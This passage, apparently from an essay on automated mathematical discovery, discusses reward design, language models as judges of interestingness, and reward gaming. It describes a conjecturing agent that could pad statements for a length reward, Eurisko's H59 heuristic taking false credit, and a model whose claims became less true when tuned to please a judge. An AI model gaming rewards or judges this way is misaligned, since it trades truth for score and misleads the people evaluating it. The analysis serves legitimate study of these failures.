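A program can also face an opponent. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes a conjecturing agent that gets its largest reward when a statement passes a threshold for provability. A sceptical agent then loses the same amount, which gives it an incentive to make success harder by controlling which data the conjecturing agent sees. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements, as a simple proxy for complexity, but it could earn this reward by padding them.

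### Can a language model recognise an interesting result?

A judge that is hard to trick is still of little use if it judges interestingness poorly. Gangloff compared a language model's ratings with the choices of mathematicians who contribute to Mathlib, the main library of formal proofs in Lean, and list the main results of each file. Given only the statements, the model ranked a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield in 76% of pairs. A weighted sum of simple features, such as proof length relative to statement length, did so in 78% of pairs, and combining the two did so in 81%.

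For definitions, the model scored only 55%, where guessing would give 50%. It also struggled to pick the real theorem from a group of close variants, such as special cases and generalisations, succeeding 45% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice. These results matter for exploration because a program that invents its own concepts must constantly choose between new definitions and between similar statements. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

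How often later work used a definition indicated its importance better than its form did. For theorems, later use gave no information beyond the other features. Gangloff therefore suggests that a program keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. But a program can't develop every definition far enough to judge it this way.

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) had six language models judge the novelty of research ideas, varying the instructions, the amount of reasoning and the access to related work, and found the judgements highly unstable. Mishra and colleagues found that some models confuse interest with difficulty. When models designed for step-by-step reasoning rated contest problems, their interest and difficulty ratings had a correlation of at least 0.9, while people's ratings were not highly correlated. A reward based on such a model would mostly reward difficulty,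 as Minimo's does.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that matching human taste is the right aim for a program meant to keep learning. The program may learn nothing from a problem that would teach a person something, because it has different knowledge and learns differently.

### Were the rewards to blame?

The early programs may have failed mainly because they had too few good ideas to choose from. Lenat blamed missing heuristics and the fit between Lisp and mathematics, and Haase blamed an operation that could not work on its own results. If they were right, AM's decline provides little evidence about rewards.

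The earlier calculation supports this view. Suppose a weaker generator produces candidates whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1. The best of 1,000 then has an expected value of 0.65. Even with a perfect score, a program using this generator would do worse than one with the better generator and the noisy score, whose top-scoring candidate had an expected value of 1.45.

Haase's cycle of discovery gives another reason to prioritize the generator. The number of possible definitions grows exponentially as long as a program can reuse its results. Without reuse, an operation that takes two inputs can produce at most 10,000 results from 100 concepts, whatever the reward.

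This explains exhaustion well, but it does not explain gaming. A better generator would only have produced more discoveries that H59 could be wrongly credited with. A weak generator may have made false credit relatively more rewarding, since genuine discoveries were rare, but the fault was in the rule for assigning credit.

The recent experiments separate the two explanations better than the old programs do. On the first of Yang and Shi's tables, 79% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's claims were true when it simply wrote ten, but only 43% were true when the instructions had been revised to please the judge. The model could produce better claims, so a weak generator can't explain the drop. Eurisko offers no such comparison. Lenat does not say how many other heuristics gained worth the way H59 did, so H59's case shows that gaming was possible but not how common it was.
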